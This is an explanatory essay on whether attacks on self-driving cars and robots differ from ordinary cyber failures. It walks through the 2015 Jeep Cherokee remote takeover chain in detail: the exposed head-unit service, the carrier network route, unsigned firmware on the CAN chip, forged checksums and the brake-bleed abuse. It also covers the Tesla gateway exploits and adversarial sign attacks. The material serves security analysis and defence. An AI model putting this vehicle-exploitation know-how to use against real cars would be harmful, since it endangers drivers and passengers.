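# Whether attacks on self-driving cars and robots differ in kind from ordinary cybersecurity failures

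## How a connected car or robot works, and what a difference in kind would mean

Self-driving cars and robots are moving machines controlled by computers, and an attack on one is a deliberate attempt to make it act against the wishes of its maker, owner or passengers. Researchers have demonstrated two broad types of attack. In the first, the attacker breaks into the machine's software, often over a radio link, and sends false commands to the brakes, steering or motors, as two researchers did to a moving Jeep in 2015. In the second, the attacker changes what reaches the sensors without breaking into the software, using methods such as a sticker on a road sign or a laser pointed at the roof, and software that is running as designed produces the wrong answer. Security engineers have decades of experience with break-ins. People in the field disagree about whether manipulating sensor input is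 a similar problem or a different kind of problem, and much of the disagreement depends on details of how the machines work.

### From the sensors to the brakes

A driverless car approaches a stop sign in the rain while a pedestrian waits at the kerb. In the standard design, the decision to brake passes through five stages, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

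A self-driving car uses several kinds of sensor because each one misses something. The robotaxi company Waymo (2024) says its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, plus microphones on the outside. A camera picks up the word on the sign and the colour of a traffic light. Lidar sends out laser light and measures the reflection to find the pedestrian's distance and shape. Radar does something similar with radio waves, also measures speed, and keeps working in rain or fog that would block a camera's view. The microphones pick up sirens. A GPS receiver works out the car's position from satellite signals, and motion sensors record how it is accelerating and turning. The sensors overlap by design, and Waymo (2026) describes lidar and radar as the backup when a camera's view is limited.

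The perception stage turns these readings into objects, lanes and signs. For the stop sign, the usual output is a box around part of the image and a label. Kapse points out that this summary drops context that later stages could have used. Alongside perception, a localisation step compares the readings with a stored map to work out exactly where the car is. Prediction then forecasts where everyone else will be over the next several seconds, including whether a pedestrian will step out. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into commands for the throttle, steering and brakes. Actuators, which are motors and valves, carry out the commands.

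In a simple chain like this, each stage uses the previous stage's output without checking it. If perception labels the stop sign as something else, even a planner that works perfectly will send the car through the junction without stopping. Kapse gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

Some of these stages are learned from data, and others are ordinary code written by programmers. Perception is the clearest example of a learned stage, because nobody has managed to write rules that reliably pick out a pedestrian from a grid of pixels. Prediction is commonly learned too. For a long time, planning relied mostly on hand-written rules, and control used textbook engineering methods. A stage can also combine learned and hand-written parts. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) notes that a single module may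 mix signal processing, computer vision and machine learning.

According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole stack from camera input to vehicle actuation with one neural network and removed thousands of lines of rule-based code. In a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said one reason for the change was that human values proved very hard to write as code, though the old modular design was easier to debug. Engineers call the new approach "end-to-end" because training adjusts everything from the sensor inputs to the final output together.

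Waymo's driving system keeps some internal divisions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large learned parts. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects. Another is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text or actions. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. The vision-language model helps with unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it is too slow for real-time control, so it supplies hints while the rest of the system handles fast reactions. A separate validation layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so the learned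 parts are not checked by conventional code alone.

All this is the company's account of its own product. Understanding AI's reporter, who read Waymo's research papers and interviewed its co-chief executive, suspected that the real gap between Waymo and its rivals is smaller than either side admits. For security purposes that seems about right, since in both designs learned networks sit between the camera and the brakes. The remaining difference matters for finding errors. If a system produces an explicit list of objects, an engineer or a checking program can see that the stop sign is missing from it. A single network that goes from pixels to steering need not contain such a list.

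Robots follow the same chain, with joints and grippers in place of wheels. Many robots and experimental cars pass data between the stages through shared software called middleware. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Robot Operating System is the most common example in self-driving research. Cars and robots may also share learned parts. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Elluswamy expects Tesla's driving architecture to extend to Optimus, its humanoid robot.

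The outcome of a mistake depends heavily on whether a person is supervising. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels the industry uses to classify driving systems. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must watch it the whole time. PAVE (2026), a public-education campaign, tells drivers in a handout, "You must constantly supervise". At Level 4, the car drives itself within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, and the people inside are passengers. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, tells buyers that every vehicle on sale in the country needs the driver's full attention, even if its system can handle a whole city trip. Some in the industry call such systems "L2++", but the driver is as responsible as in any other Level 2 car. If the driver is paying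 attention, a Level 2 car has a safeguard against attacks in addition to those in its software.

### The way in through the network

Cars were computer networks before anyone tried to make them drive themselves. *Security of Emergent Automotive Systems* (Lopez, Malawade and colleagues, 2019) reports that a modern car has hundreds of electronic control units. Each is a small computer that runs one vehicle function, such as the brakes, the steering or the door locks. The units exchange messages over shared wiring, most importantly the CAN bus.

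The designers of the CAN bus achieved their goals of little wiring and no lost messages, but they included no way to check who sent a message. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (Pham and Xiong, 2020) explains that every message goes to every unit on the bus and has no field for authentication or even for the sender's identity. An attacker who takes over one unit can therefore read all the traffic and broadcast false messages. The design was reasonable for a closed system but became a poor one when manufacturers added a phone connection.

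The connection usually ends in the head unit, the dashboard computer for radio, navigation and connectivity. It may have links to the mobile-phone network, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and the maker's servers can often send the car new software over the air. Convenience features also connect the head unit to the systems that drive the car. For example, Lopez and colleagues note that many cars turn the music up as they go faster, so the radio needs speed data.

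An attacker typically starts by reaching one of the wireless links, or a server that the car trusts, and then finds a software error that lets them run their own program on the head unit. From there they send messages onto the CAN bus, and the control units act on them. Lopez and colleagues report that Tencent's Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research team, found remote attacks on the Tesla Model S that included the over-the-air update system. Almost any modern car also has a diagnostic port inside, which mechanics plug into and many makers use to load new software. An attacker generally has to get into the car to use it.

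An attack can combine the two routes, using a conventional break-in to deceive the system's perception, the part that interprets the road. Curran and colleagues describe such an attack on Apollo 7.0, an open-source self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Malicious code in the firmware altered sensor data on its way to perception and caused emergency braking or collisions.

### Four terms

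A vulnerability is a condition in a system that lets someone violate its security policy, the rules about who may do what. A brake controller that obeys any message on the bus, whoever sent it, has a vulnerability. It is less clear whether a neural network that misreads a defaced sign has one, because few security policies cover road signs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the points where an attacker can try to enter it, cause an effect on it or extract data from it. A car's modem and diagnostic port plainly qualify. Under the "cause an effect" wording, so does the camera lens and, indirectly, anything the camera might be pointed at.

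An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model get it wrong. Curran and colleagues collect several from the research literature, including patterns projected onto road signs, marks on the pavement that mislead a lane detector, and clothing that makes a pedestrian hard to detect. In each case, the camera accurately records a scene that someone has tampered with.

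Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor a false physical signal, such as light, radio waves or sound. A laser aimed at a lidar can make an obstacle appear where the road is empty, or remove a real one from the data. GPS can also be spoofed because, as Pham and Xiong note, its signals contain nothing a receiver could use to confirm their source. Spoofing is easy to confuse with an adversarial example, since both start outside the car, but spoofing also works on systems with no learned component, such as a GPS receiver.

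### What "different in kind" could mean

People who argue about whether these attacks are new often mean different things by "new", and at least five meanings are worth distinguishing.

1. Is the cause a mistake or a property of training? If a programmer forgets to check the length of an incoming message, a colleague can point to the faulty line. When a network misreads an altered sign there may be no such line. Its engineers may have trained it in the normal way and seen it do well on normal signs.

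2. Must the attacker get inside? A forged brake message has to reach the bus. A sticker only has to reach the street. This is a separate matter from distance. Pham and Xiong sort attacks by whether the attacker must physically touch the car, and on that scheme a break-in over the phone network and a laser fired from the pavement both count as remote, although only the break-in puts anyone inside the software.

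3. Can the flaw be repaired? A software error normally ends with a patch, if the patch reaches the car. (Lopez and colleagues warn that cars stay on the road for a decade or more, and that their control units often lack the memory and computing power for standard protections such as encryption.) With a trained model the open issue is whether retraining removes the weakness or only the one instance that somebody reported.

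4. How many machines does one attack reach? An error in a modem's software may expose every car with that modem, wherever it is parked. A doctored sign affects the cars that drive past it. On the other hand, a maker that installs the same network across a fleet installs the same blind spots, so a pattern that works on one car may work on all of them.

5. What harm follows? A stolen password does not weigh two tonnes. But a wrong label is not yet a crash either, since another sensor, the map, a validation layer or a human supervisor may stop the error before it reaches the brakes. Curran and colleagues complain that researchers who attack perception seldom find out whether the car would have done anything dangerous.

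The answers to these questions can differ for the same attack. GPS spoofing involves no training and no intrusion, and it works less because of a programmer's mistake than because the signal was designed without a way to verify its origin. It looks unusual on the second question, but on the first it has nothing to do with learning. Anyone who says that an attack is, or is not, different in kind should say which question they are answering.

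There are three main views on these questions. Many automotive-security engineers hold that the attacks are ordinary security failures in an unfamiliar product. Lopez and colleagues, writing mainly about in-vehicle networks, call attacks on cars "obvious instances of general cybersecurity problems", though they add that the usual remedies do not transfer directly. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, for which NIST (2025) has published a separate taxonomy and glossary, tend to hold that learned components fail in a new way. The third view, that the physical world makes the difference, is most common among people who study sensors and control systems, and they would say much the same about a machine with no neural network.

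## The 2015 remote takeover of a Jeep Cherokee

In 2015 two researchers took over parts of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a reporter drove it on a highway outside St. Louis. The researchers were Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, who directed vehicle security research at the consultancy IOActive. Their attack is a useful baseline for judging newer ones because they published nearly every step of it and no step involved a trained model.

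### The objection about physical access

The research behind the attack began at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego. *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues, 2010) showed that someone who plugged into a car's internal network could send messages over the CAN bus to falsify the speedometer, stop the engine, and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did.

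Many people were unimpressed, because an attacker needed access to the car's wiring to send those messages, and anyone with that access could also cut a brake line. In 2011, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues from the same two universities conceded in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* that the criticism was fair. They looked for ways to attack a car without touching it.

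The researchers could take over their test car through a music CD, the tool that mechanics plug into the diagnostic port, Bluetooth or the phone network. The car was a mid-priced sedan with fewer than 30 control units, and its maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of that year's model. One doctored song played normally on a PC but sent forged messages onto the car's internal network when the car's CD player read it. The researchers also wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next, for the mechanics' tool. A single infected tool could pass the worm to other tools nearby, and each of those could infect the cars it serviced.

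The phone attack took the most work. The car had a telematics unit, a built-in phone that calls for help after a crash, and it could receive data as tones over an ordinary voice call. The software that decoded the tones accepted packets of up to 1,024 bytes, but the program behind it reserved only about 100 bytes for them. A longer packet overwrote the neighbouring memory, an error called a buffer overflow, and the researchers used the excess to run their own code. Callers had to prove their identity, but a second error made the unit accept a wrong answer on roughly one call in 256, so the researchers kept calling until it did. They also got in by dialling the car from an office phone and playing a recording into the mouthpiece from an iPod. In another test, two cars more than 1,000 miles apart sounded a chime in response to the same command.

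Checkoway and colleagues began by asking whether vulnerabilities in cars have the same origin as those in desktop software. The errors they found were of familiar types, but the Bluetooth and phone flaws were both in custom code that joined a supplier's product to the rest of the car. The researchers put part of the blame on the structure of the car industry.

Miller and Valasek started work on cars in 2012, with a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015), the universities had not named their car or explained the attacks in detail, so other researchers had little to build on. The pair wired their computers into a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius, and published their tools and the exact messages that worked. Carmakers again responded that the attacks needed physical access. Toyota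 said it focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the vehicle and believed its systems were secure.

The carmakers had boasted about their remote security, so Miller and Valasek decided to attack an unmodified car from a distance. In 2014 they compared the internal designs of many models. The Cherokee, which they could afford, was one of three that combined many wireless connections, a simple internal network and plenty of features that let a computer move the car.

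### From the mobile network to the CAN bus

The Jeep's head unit, made by Harman Kardon and sold by Fiat Chrysler as Uconnect, connected to both of the car's CAN buses. Miller and Valasek guessed that whoever controlled the head unit could reach every control unit in the car. They were right, although reaching them took several stages.

The Jeep's head unit ran a standard messaging service that lets programs on a computer send each other requests. Such a service normally accepts requests only from programs on the same machine, but the Jeep's also accepted outside connections and required no password. Security engineers would classify this as missing authentication, made worse by exposing an internal service to a network. Valasek and Miller suspected that the service's designers had never expected it to receive hostile data.

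The pair first reached the service through the car's Wi-Fi hotspot. An attacker could use this route only within about 32 metres of a car whose owner paid about $35 a month for the hotspot. The head unit generated the hotspot's password from its clock time when it first started up, before it had learned the correct time. On the researchers' own Jeep, the only car on which they tested this, that left a few dozen passwords to try.

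Then they checked the mobile-phone connection and found the same service open there. They assumed that Sprint, the carrier, would block connections between customers' devices, so they bought miniature phone masts on eBay to create a small network of their own. They didn't need them. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, reached the Jeep in St. Louis over Sprint's network. Sprint was the second company to contribute a weakness, since it let any device on its network connect to any other across the country.

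Next, Miller and Valasek needed to make the head unit run their software. They looked for a command injection flaw, in which a program builds a system command from outside text without checking it, so an attacker can include an extra command in the text. They found one in the navigation software but didn't need it, because the same software offered a function designed to run any command it received with full administrator rights. Someone had built this function deliberately, and the mistake was to let strangers use it. With that access, the pair could read the car's location, set the fan and the radio volume, put a picture on the screen and disable the radio's knobs.

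They still could not control the brakes, because the head unit's main processor could not send messages on the CAN bus. A separate, low-power chip in the same box did that. But the main processor could install new software on the chip, and the chip did not check for a cryptographic signature, which proves that software comes from its maker. The pair spent several weeks figuring out how the original software worked, then wrote a modified version that passed their commands to the bus.

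The missing signature check may have been the most important mistake in the chain. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) doubts that he and Valasek would have gone beyond showing that they could take over a car's radio if the chip had verified its software. He adds that Tencent's Keen Security Lab got past a similar chip in a Tesla Model S in the same way, and that Tesla then added signature checks.

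Once on the bus, the pair could send messages that appeared to come from other parts of the car, since the CAN bus has no way to confirm a sender. Some of the Jeep's messages did end with a checksum, a short number computed from the rest of the message. A checksum reveals accidental damage from causes such as electrical noise, but anyone who knows the formula can compute a valid one for a forgery. Miller and Valasek found the formula in the parking-assistance unit's software. They could then flash the turn signals, work the door locks and put a false reading on the rev counter.

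Most of these weaknesses have obvious fixes, such as a password or a signature check. The bus is harder to fix because adding authentication would affect every control unit on the network.

### How parking assistance put the steering within reach

In 2011 Checkoway and colleagues described steering as one of the last parts of a car outside computer control, except in models that parked themselves. By the time of the Jeep attack, computer-controlled steering had spread to ordinary family cars. A car that parks itself or keeps itself in its lane needs a motor to turn the wheel and a computer to control the motor, so the power-steering unit has to accept commands over the bus. Miller and Valasek had already used this to steer a car with forged messages in experiments that relied on a wired connection.

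The Jeep had a full set of such features. Its parking system could steer the car into a space. A lane-departure system used a camera to detect lane markings and adjusted the steering if the car drifted. Adaptive cruise control and a collision-warning system could both apply the brakes. Valasek and Miller believed these features made driving safer, but each also let a computer, and so potentially an attacker, control the steering or brakes.

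The forged steering messages bypassed the camera and the software that read its images, so the attack did not involve fooling the car about its surroundings, and better or worse perception would have made no difference. In a Level 4 self-driving car, software must be able to operate the steering, brakes and throttle at any speed. If an intruder can send convincing commands to those parts, recognising stop signs accurately will not protect the car.

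The brake attacks were less closely tied to automation. The university researchers had interfered with brakes in 2010 by sending messages on the bus, and the most dangerous brake attack on the Jeep relied on a maintenance function. Mechanics bleed brakes to remove air from the hydraulic lines, and a mechanic's computer can tell the car to help. Miller and Valasek sent that instruction while the Jeep was moving, and the pedal stopped working. On the Prius, however, driver assistance had opened a new route. The pair flooded the bus with messages that imitated the collision-prevention system's request to brake. The real system was sending the opposite message, and the brake unit acted on whichever arrived more often.

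### What held the attack back

Two features of the Jeep limited what forged messages could do. First, most control units ignored diagnostic messages, which mechanics use for tests and repairs, once the car was travelling faster than about 5 to 10 mph. The instructions to cut fuel to the engine and to bleed the brakes were both diagnostic messages.

The other was a check for contradictions. When Miller and Valasek tried the Prius attack on the Jeep, the brake unit received both their commands to brake and genuine commands not to, so it switched off collision prevention. The driver lost a safety feature but kept control of the brakes. Parking assistance also shut down when it received conflicting steering messages, having moved the wheel only slightly, if at all.

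The pair could get around the contradiction check by silencing the genuine sender. A control unit in diagnostic mode stops sending its normal messages, leaving only the pair's forged versions on the bus. But this too worked only at low speed, because it required a diagnostic message. They admitted they had made little effort to find a better way, since they mainly wanted to prove that a remote attack was possible. They also noted that the low-speed restriction relied on the car's own speed reading, which an attacker might learn to forge.

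### On the highway and in the empty lot

Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, was driving the Jeep. Later accounts often merge two stages of his drive, but the difference between them matters for judging the danger.

On the highway, Miller and Valasek tampered with the air conditioning, the radio and the windscreen wipers, and then cut the transmission. In Greenberg's account, reposted in Hot Air's *How hackers can remotely kill a car doing 70 mph* (2015), the accelerator stopped working as he came to a long overpass with no hard shoulder. The engine revved, the Jeep slowed to a crawl, and a large truck approached from behind. Greenberg wrote that the transmission failed, although PBS News Hour reported in a summary that the researchers killed the engine on the highway.

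He then rolled down an exit ramp, restored the transmission by turning the ignition off and on, and found an empty lot for the rest of the experiment, according to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (2015). At low speeds, the hackers could do more alarming things, namely stop the engine completely, brake abruptly and disable the brakes. CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) quotes *Wired* as reporting that they could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse.

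The 2015 attack showed that a stranger could remotely cut a Jeep's power on a highway, and a car that loses power on a busy overpass can cause a fatal crash. Nobody showed that year that a stranger could also steer a Jeep off a highway at full speed.

Miller and Valasek overcame the low-speed restriction in 2016. Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking* reports that they turned the steering wheel 90 degrees at 60 mph and affected the accelerator and brakes at high speed. One test left the Jeep in a muddy ditch. Miller confirms that further research gave them control of steering and braking at speed. Sprint had by then closed the original route into the car, so the result is best read as evidence of what a forged message can do once it is on the bus. The speed check and the contradiction check had made the attack harder, but neither could distinguish a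 forged message from a genuine one.

### How many cars

Only Fiat Chrysler knew how many cars had the flaw, so Miller and Valasek estimated the number using mark and recapture, a method from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later makes a second catch. A smaller share of marked fish in the second catch means the lake holds more fish. The basic estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of marked fish in the second.

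The pair scanned Sprint's network for cars with the open service and noted each car's identification number. One session found 2,695 cars, with 21 duplicates. They used a slightly adjusted version of the formula that suits small numbers of repeats:

2,694 × 2,694 ÷ 19 ≈ 382,000, plus or minus about 89,000

That gave a range of 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles. News reports tended to use the upper figure. For example, *Your car isn't safe from hackers. Here's why* (Hackett, 2015) reported "as many as 471,000". The margin is one standard deviation, so the true number could easily have fallen outside the range even if the method suited the problem perfectly.

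Fiat Chrysler later recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the pair conceded that their figure had been a bit low. They had already warned that their scan did not quite match the assumptions of mark and recapture, which works best when every animal is equally likely to be caught. A Jeep responds to a scan only while it is switched on, so heavily used cars appear repeatedly while a rarely driven one may never appear, which lowers the estimate. The recall also covered every model that might have the flaw, whether or not a particular car was reachable.

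Both numbers count cars that were exposed to attack. Miller and Valasek did not break into the cars they found, which included Ram pickups, Dodge Vipers and Chrysler 200s, and they had worked out the physical attacks only for the 2014 Cherokee. Finding the right messages for the Ford and the Toyota had taken them a year. An attacker could probably have tracked any of these vehicles straight away, but controlling the brakes might have required new research for each model. The need for new research offers less protection than it seems to, because manufacturers tend to build many models on a few shared platforms, as Checkoway and colleagues note.

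Miller and Valasek also saw that someone could write a worm for cars. An infected Jeep could search Sprint's network for other vulnerable Jeeps and infect them without any action by their drivers. They called the idea "really interesting and scary" and begged readers not to try it, and there is no sign that anyone did.

### From first report to recall

Miller and Valasek told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed messaging service in October 2014. They then knew only of the Wi-Fi route, so an attacker seemed to need to be within a few car lengths of the vehicle. In March 2015 they reported that they could replace the software on the chip that sends messages to the CAN bus, and said they would present their work at the Black Hat and DEFCON security conferences that August. In May, seven months after their first report, they told the company that the service was also open over the mobile network,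 which meant that an attacker could reach vehicles across the country.

In July the researchers gave advance copies of their paper to Fiat Chrysler, Harman Kardon, NHTSA and QNX, the company behind the head unit's operating system. Fiat Chrysler released a patch on 16 July, and *Wired* published its article on 21 July. On 24 July Fiat Chrysler announced a voluntary recall of 1.4 million vehicles. Sprint blocked traffic to the vulnerable service the same day, although a company statement quoted by the CERT Coordination Center dates the block to 23 July. Valasek and Miller published the full technical account on 5 August.

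Owners had to install the patch themselves or take the car to a dealer, so for a time many cars would have gone without it. Sprint's block protected all of them at once, and their owners didn't have to do anything. After that, an attacker had to get close enough to an unpatched Jeep to use its Wi-Fi or a miniature phone mast. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no real-world case of anyone remotely hacking one of its vehicles without permission.

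Miller and Valasek did not study the patch in depth, but they confirmed its main effect, that the head unit no longer accepted incoming connections. This blocked the way in but did not change the bus itself, where a forged message would still look genuine. The CERT Coordination Center similarly called software updates "a necessary but insufficient defensive activity" and urged manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and communications.

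### The researchers' own conclusions

Miller and Valasek went on to work on car security for the industry. Both were at General Motors by the time they gave a keynote in Seattle, *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* (2025), about the attack and how the car industry had changed since.

Miller had set out his own lessons six years earlier, when he was an engineer at the self-driving company Cruise. It bothered him that he and Valasek had attacked the Jeep successfully hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units tens of times, yet the car never reported a problem to Chrysler or took any serious defensive action. He wanted cars to detect attacks, warn the driver and perhaps switch off the features that are easiest to misuse. He was also disappointed that so few researchers had followed them into the field. Keen Security Lab was the only group he could name that had produced similar work.

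His main conclusion was that securing a car takes no fundamentally new ideas, because a car is a small network of computers and companies already know how to protect those. He recommended exposing fewer services, verifying the software that runs on each computer, keeping networks apart and watching for unusual behaviour. The Jeep attack supports his view well, since a closed service or a signature check would probably have stopped it before it reached the brakes. But his evidence came from the Jeep and a similar attack on a Tesla, and in both cases the attackers got into the car's software first.

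## The view that these are ordinary security failures

In August 2018, three years after the Jeep attack, Miller and Valasek told the Black Hat security conference how they would protect a car with no driver. Both worked at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, and between them they had also worked at Uber and the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing. According to Threatpost's *Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller* (2018), they thought the best defences were those engineers already used on company networks and industrial control systems, and they saw no need for a new branch of security.

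### Sign tricks and detailed maps

Anyone who holds this view has to account for the painted-over stop sign, which a firewall cannot block. Miller and Valasek addressed it briefly, saying that such tricks would not work on Level 4 cars, which have several types of sensor and very accurate maps (eWeek, 2018). The Register's *Say what you will about self-driving cars* (2018) quotes Miller as explaining that the cars "know where every tree and curb and stop signs are".

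If someone covers a stop sign, the camera may miss it, but the car can still stop because its map shows a stop sign at that junction. The pair dismissed GPS spoofing for a similar reason. A driverless car relies on lidar and the map for its position because they are accurate to about an inch, while GPS is much less accurate.

The argument is good for permanent signs on mapped streets but weaker for anything the map-makers could not have recorded, such as a temporary sign at roadworks. Lidar can detect such a sign, but only a camera can read it. The argument also does not cover Level 2 cars, which often have fewer types of sensor to compare, though they do have a driver. Miller began his description of the maps with "For now". He and Valasek were also defending their employer's type of product and arguing from its design, so tests on whole vehicles are better evidence either way.

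Relying on a map creates another risk. The Register notes that driverless cars update their code, neural networks and other data daily from the company's servers. An attacker who broke into those servers and deleted a stop sign from the map would remove the check that protects every car in the fleet against paint on that sign. So if Miller and Valasek were right about signs, conventional security matters even more.

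### A defence borrowed from the data centre

According to Dark Reading's *Miller & Valasek*, the pair worried most about a remote attack that gave a stranger physical control of the car. Miller said that in their 2016 experiments on the Jeep's steering, a driver who felt the wheel turn could at least resist it. A passenger in a car without a steering wheel would be unable to do this.

They listed possible entry points for an attack. From a distance, an attacker might target the car's modem, the feature that lets a remote employee assist the car, the company's fleet-management service or its software-update service. At short range, the targets were Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, the tyre-pressure monitors and the sensors. They counted the sensors as part of the attack surface but considered them much less important than the network.

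Most of their recommendations address a weakness they had exploited in the Jeep. A driverless car should accept no incoming connections, and a taxi can do without Bluetooth because each passenger rides only briefly. "If you don't need something, take it out," Miller said. The company should sign every update, and each program that runs at startup should verify the next one. The modem should have no direct connection to the CAN bus, and the passengers' tablet should be as isolated as possible from anything that controls the car. They also wanted makers to encrypt data and sign the messages that a car's computers send each other.

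Miller and Valasek thought taxi fleets had some security advantages over private cars. The cars return every day to a garage where staff can inspect and update them, and few outsiders get unsupervised access to the wiring. If a car behaves oddly, the company can order it to pull over and shut down. But the self-driving software was changing so fast that its security was hard to perfect. Most driverless cars were also production cars with added equipment, so a simple flaw in the original car could give an attacker a way into the rest of the system. Miller and Valasek wanted to make attacks so much work that attackers would choose other targets, but they never promised an unhackable car.

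Nothing on their list would stop an attack that uses a sticker. They relied instead on the maps and overlapping sensors, which engineers had included mainly to make the car drive well.

### Artificial intelligence as software

The US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the same case about AI in general in August 2023. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, two of its staff, Lai and Spring, complained that discussions of AI often "swirl with mysticism" and wrote that "AI is a type of software system."

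"Secure by design" is CISA's slogan for a policy under which manufacturers treat customers' security as a core requirement throughout a product's life, from the first idea onward, so that it is safe to use out of the box. For AI, Lai and Spring wanted developers to adopt habits that other programmers already have. For example, a program that opens a trained model's file should not run code hidden in it. They also wanted developers to give known flaws in AI systems public identification numbers, as they do for flaws in other software, and to include models and their training data in a product's list of components. OODA Loop's *US CISA Urges Security by Design for AI* (2023) summarises the post as a warning that machine-learning code is especially difficult and expensive to fix after release. That is a reason to address security early, but it also suggests that AI differs from other software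 in at least one respect.

Lai and Spring mentioned adversarial examples that make cars misbehave on road courses, and conceded that such inputs are "practically different" from the usual failures to check input, "even if they're conceptually similar". In both cases a program acts on data it should have rejected, but the check is harder to write for adversarial examples. One line of code comparing two lengths would have stopped the buffer overflow that Checkoway and colleagues used in their phone attack, while nobody knows how to write a similar check that rejects every misleading picture of a stop sign.

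Lai and Spring's main argument was that problems specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. Someone who shows a model an adversarial example wants to change the model's output. Breaking into the computer that runs the model would do that too, and attackers already know how to do it.

This is sensible advice for a company with a limited security budget, but it assumes the attacker could use either method. Someone who can deface a sign with paint probably can't break into a modem. The advice is also about what to fix first, and a lower-priority problem can still be different in kind. A maker that followed all of CISA's advice about conventional software would still have a perception system that misread some altered signs.

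### The footnote in the workshop report

Two university research centres, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, held a workshop in July 2022 on whether weaknesses in AI resemble other software vulnerabilities. The participants came from industry, universities, law and government. Spring helped organise the workshop and co-wrote the resulting report, so the report and the CISA post are not fully independent.

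In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) write that vulnerabilities in machine learning are pervasive and hard to remedy. They add in a footnote that they do not regard the vulnerabilities of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, as "different in kind from other types of vulnerabilities", including those of older machine-learning models. Their reason is that attacks on deep learning are in some ways elaborations of attacks on older methods. The main text gives the example of spammers, who have been getting past automatic filters for decades. The paper focuses on deep learning because of its growing social impact and the amount of research on it.

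On the page after the words "different in kind", the authors concede that AI vulnerabilities differ in four ways from those in traditional software, such as operating systems, servers and phone apps. People who quote only those words miss these concessions.

1. AI vulnerabilities generally come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training method. Developers often can't predict them before they have finished training the model, and can't test every input that a user might supply.
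2. A repair may mean retraining the model at considerable expense, and sometimes no repair is feasible. Retraining can also make the model worse at its normal work.
3. A vulnerability may be short-lived if the developer keeps retraining the model on new data, or may exist only in one locally adjusted copy. Neither an attack nor a defence will necessarily carry over to other versions.
4. It is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability. Someone who wears sunglasses makes a face-recognition system less reliable, but may only want to keep the sun out of their eyes.

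The first two points concern two of the questions that divide the camps: whether the cause is a mistake or a property of training, and whether anyone can repair the flaw. On both, Musser and colleagues largely agree with those who think learned components are unusual. They expect developers to put more effort into limiting damage and less into removing the flaw, and perhaps to keep systems running with flaws they know about.

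The workshop's participants deny a difference in kind because they are mainly interested in how organisations should respond. The security industry already has procedures for numbering vulnerabilities, scoring their severity and reporting them privately to the maker. The participants agreed that these procedures were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities, and didn't think the differences were large enough to justify a separate set. But they warned companies against handing the work to existing security teams without extra training, and several thought that AI vulnerabilities resembled algorithmic bias more than software flaws in some important respects.

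That claim is narrower than the footnote suggests. The report is good evidence that experts in 2022 wanted one system for handling both types of flaw. But one system can handle very different flaws, so the report gives little support to the view that the flaws themselves are alike.

### Takeovers since 2015

If attacks on self-driving cars and robots are ordinary security failures, attackers who take control of real ones should be exploiting familiar mistakes. Four well-documented cases fit that prediction.

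Tencent's Keen Security Lab attacked a Tesla in much the same way as Miller and Valasek attacked the Jeep. In September 2016 the team announced in *Car Hacking Research* (2016) that it had remotely controlled an unmodified Model S, both parked and moving. Fortune (2016) describes a video in which the researchers applied the brakes of a moving car, turned on its wipers and opened its boot.

CISA's *Tesla Gateway ECU Vulnerability* describes a chain of flaws that let an attacker start in the car's web browser, gain greater privileges on the computer running it, and reach the gateway, which connects the car's other computers to the CAN bus. The gateway did not properly validate new software, so the attacker could install a malicious version and send messages to the bus. All cars with older software were exposed if the browser was running, though CISA judged that a working attack would be hard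 to build.

Nie, Liu and Du report in *Free-Fall* that Tesla sent out an over-the-air update ten days after they submitted their research, and that it introduced code signing so that cars would check that new software came from Tesla. The Jeep's owners had needed a USB stick or a visit to a dealer to update their software.

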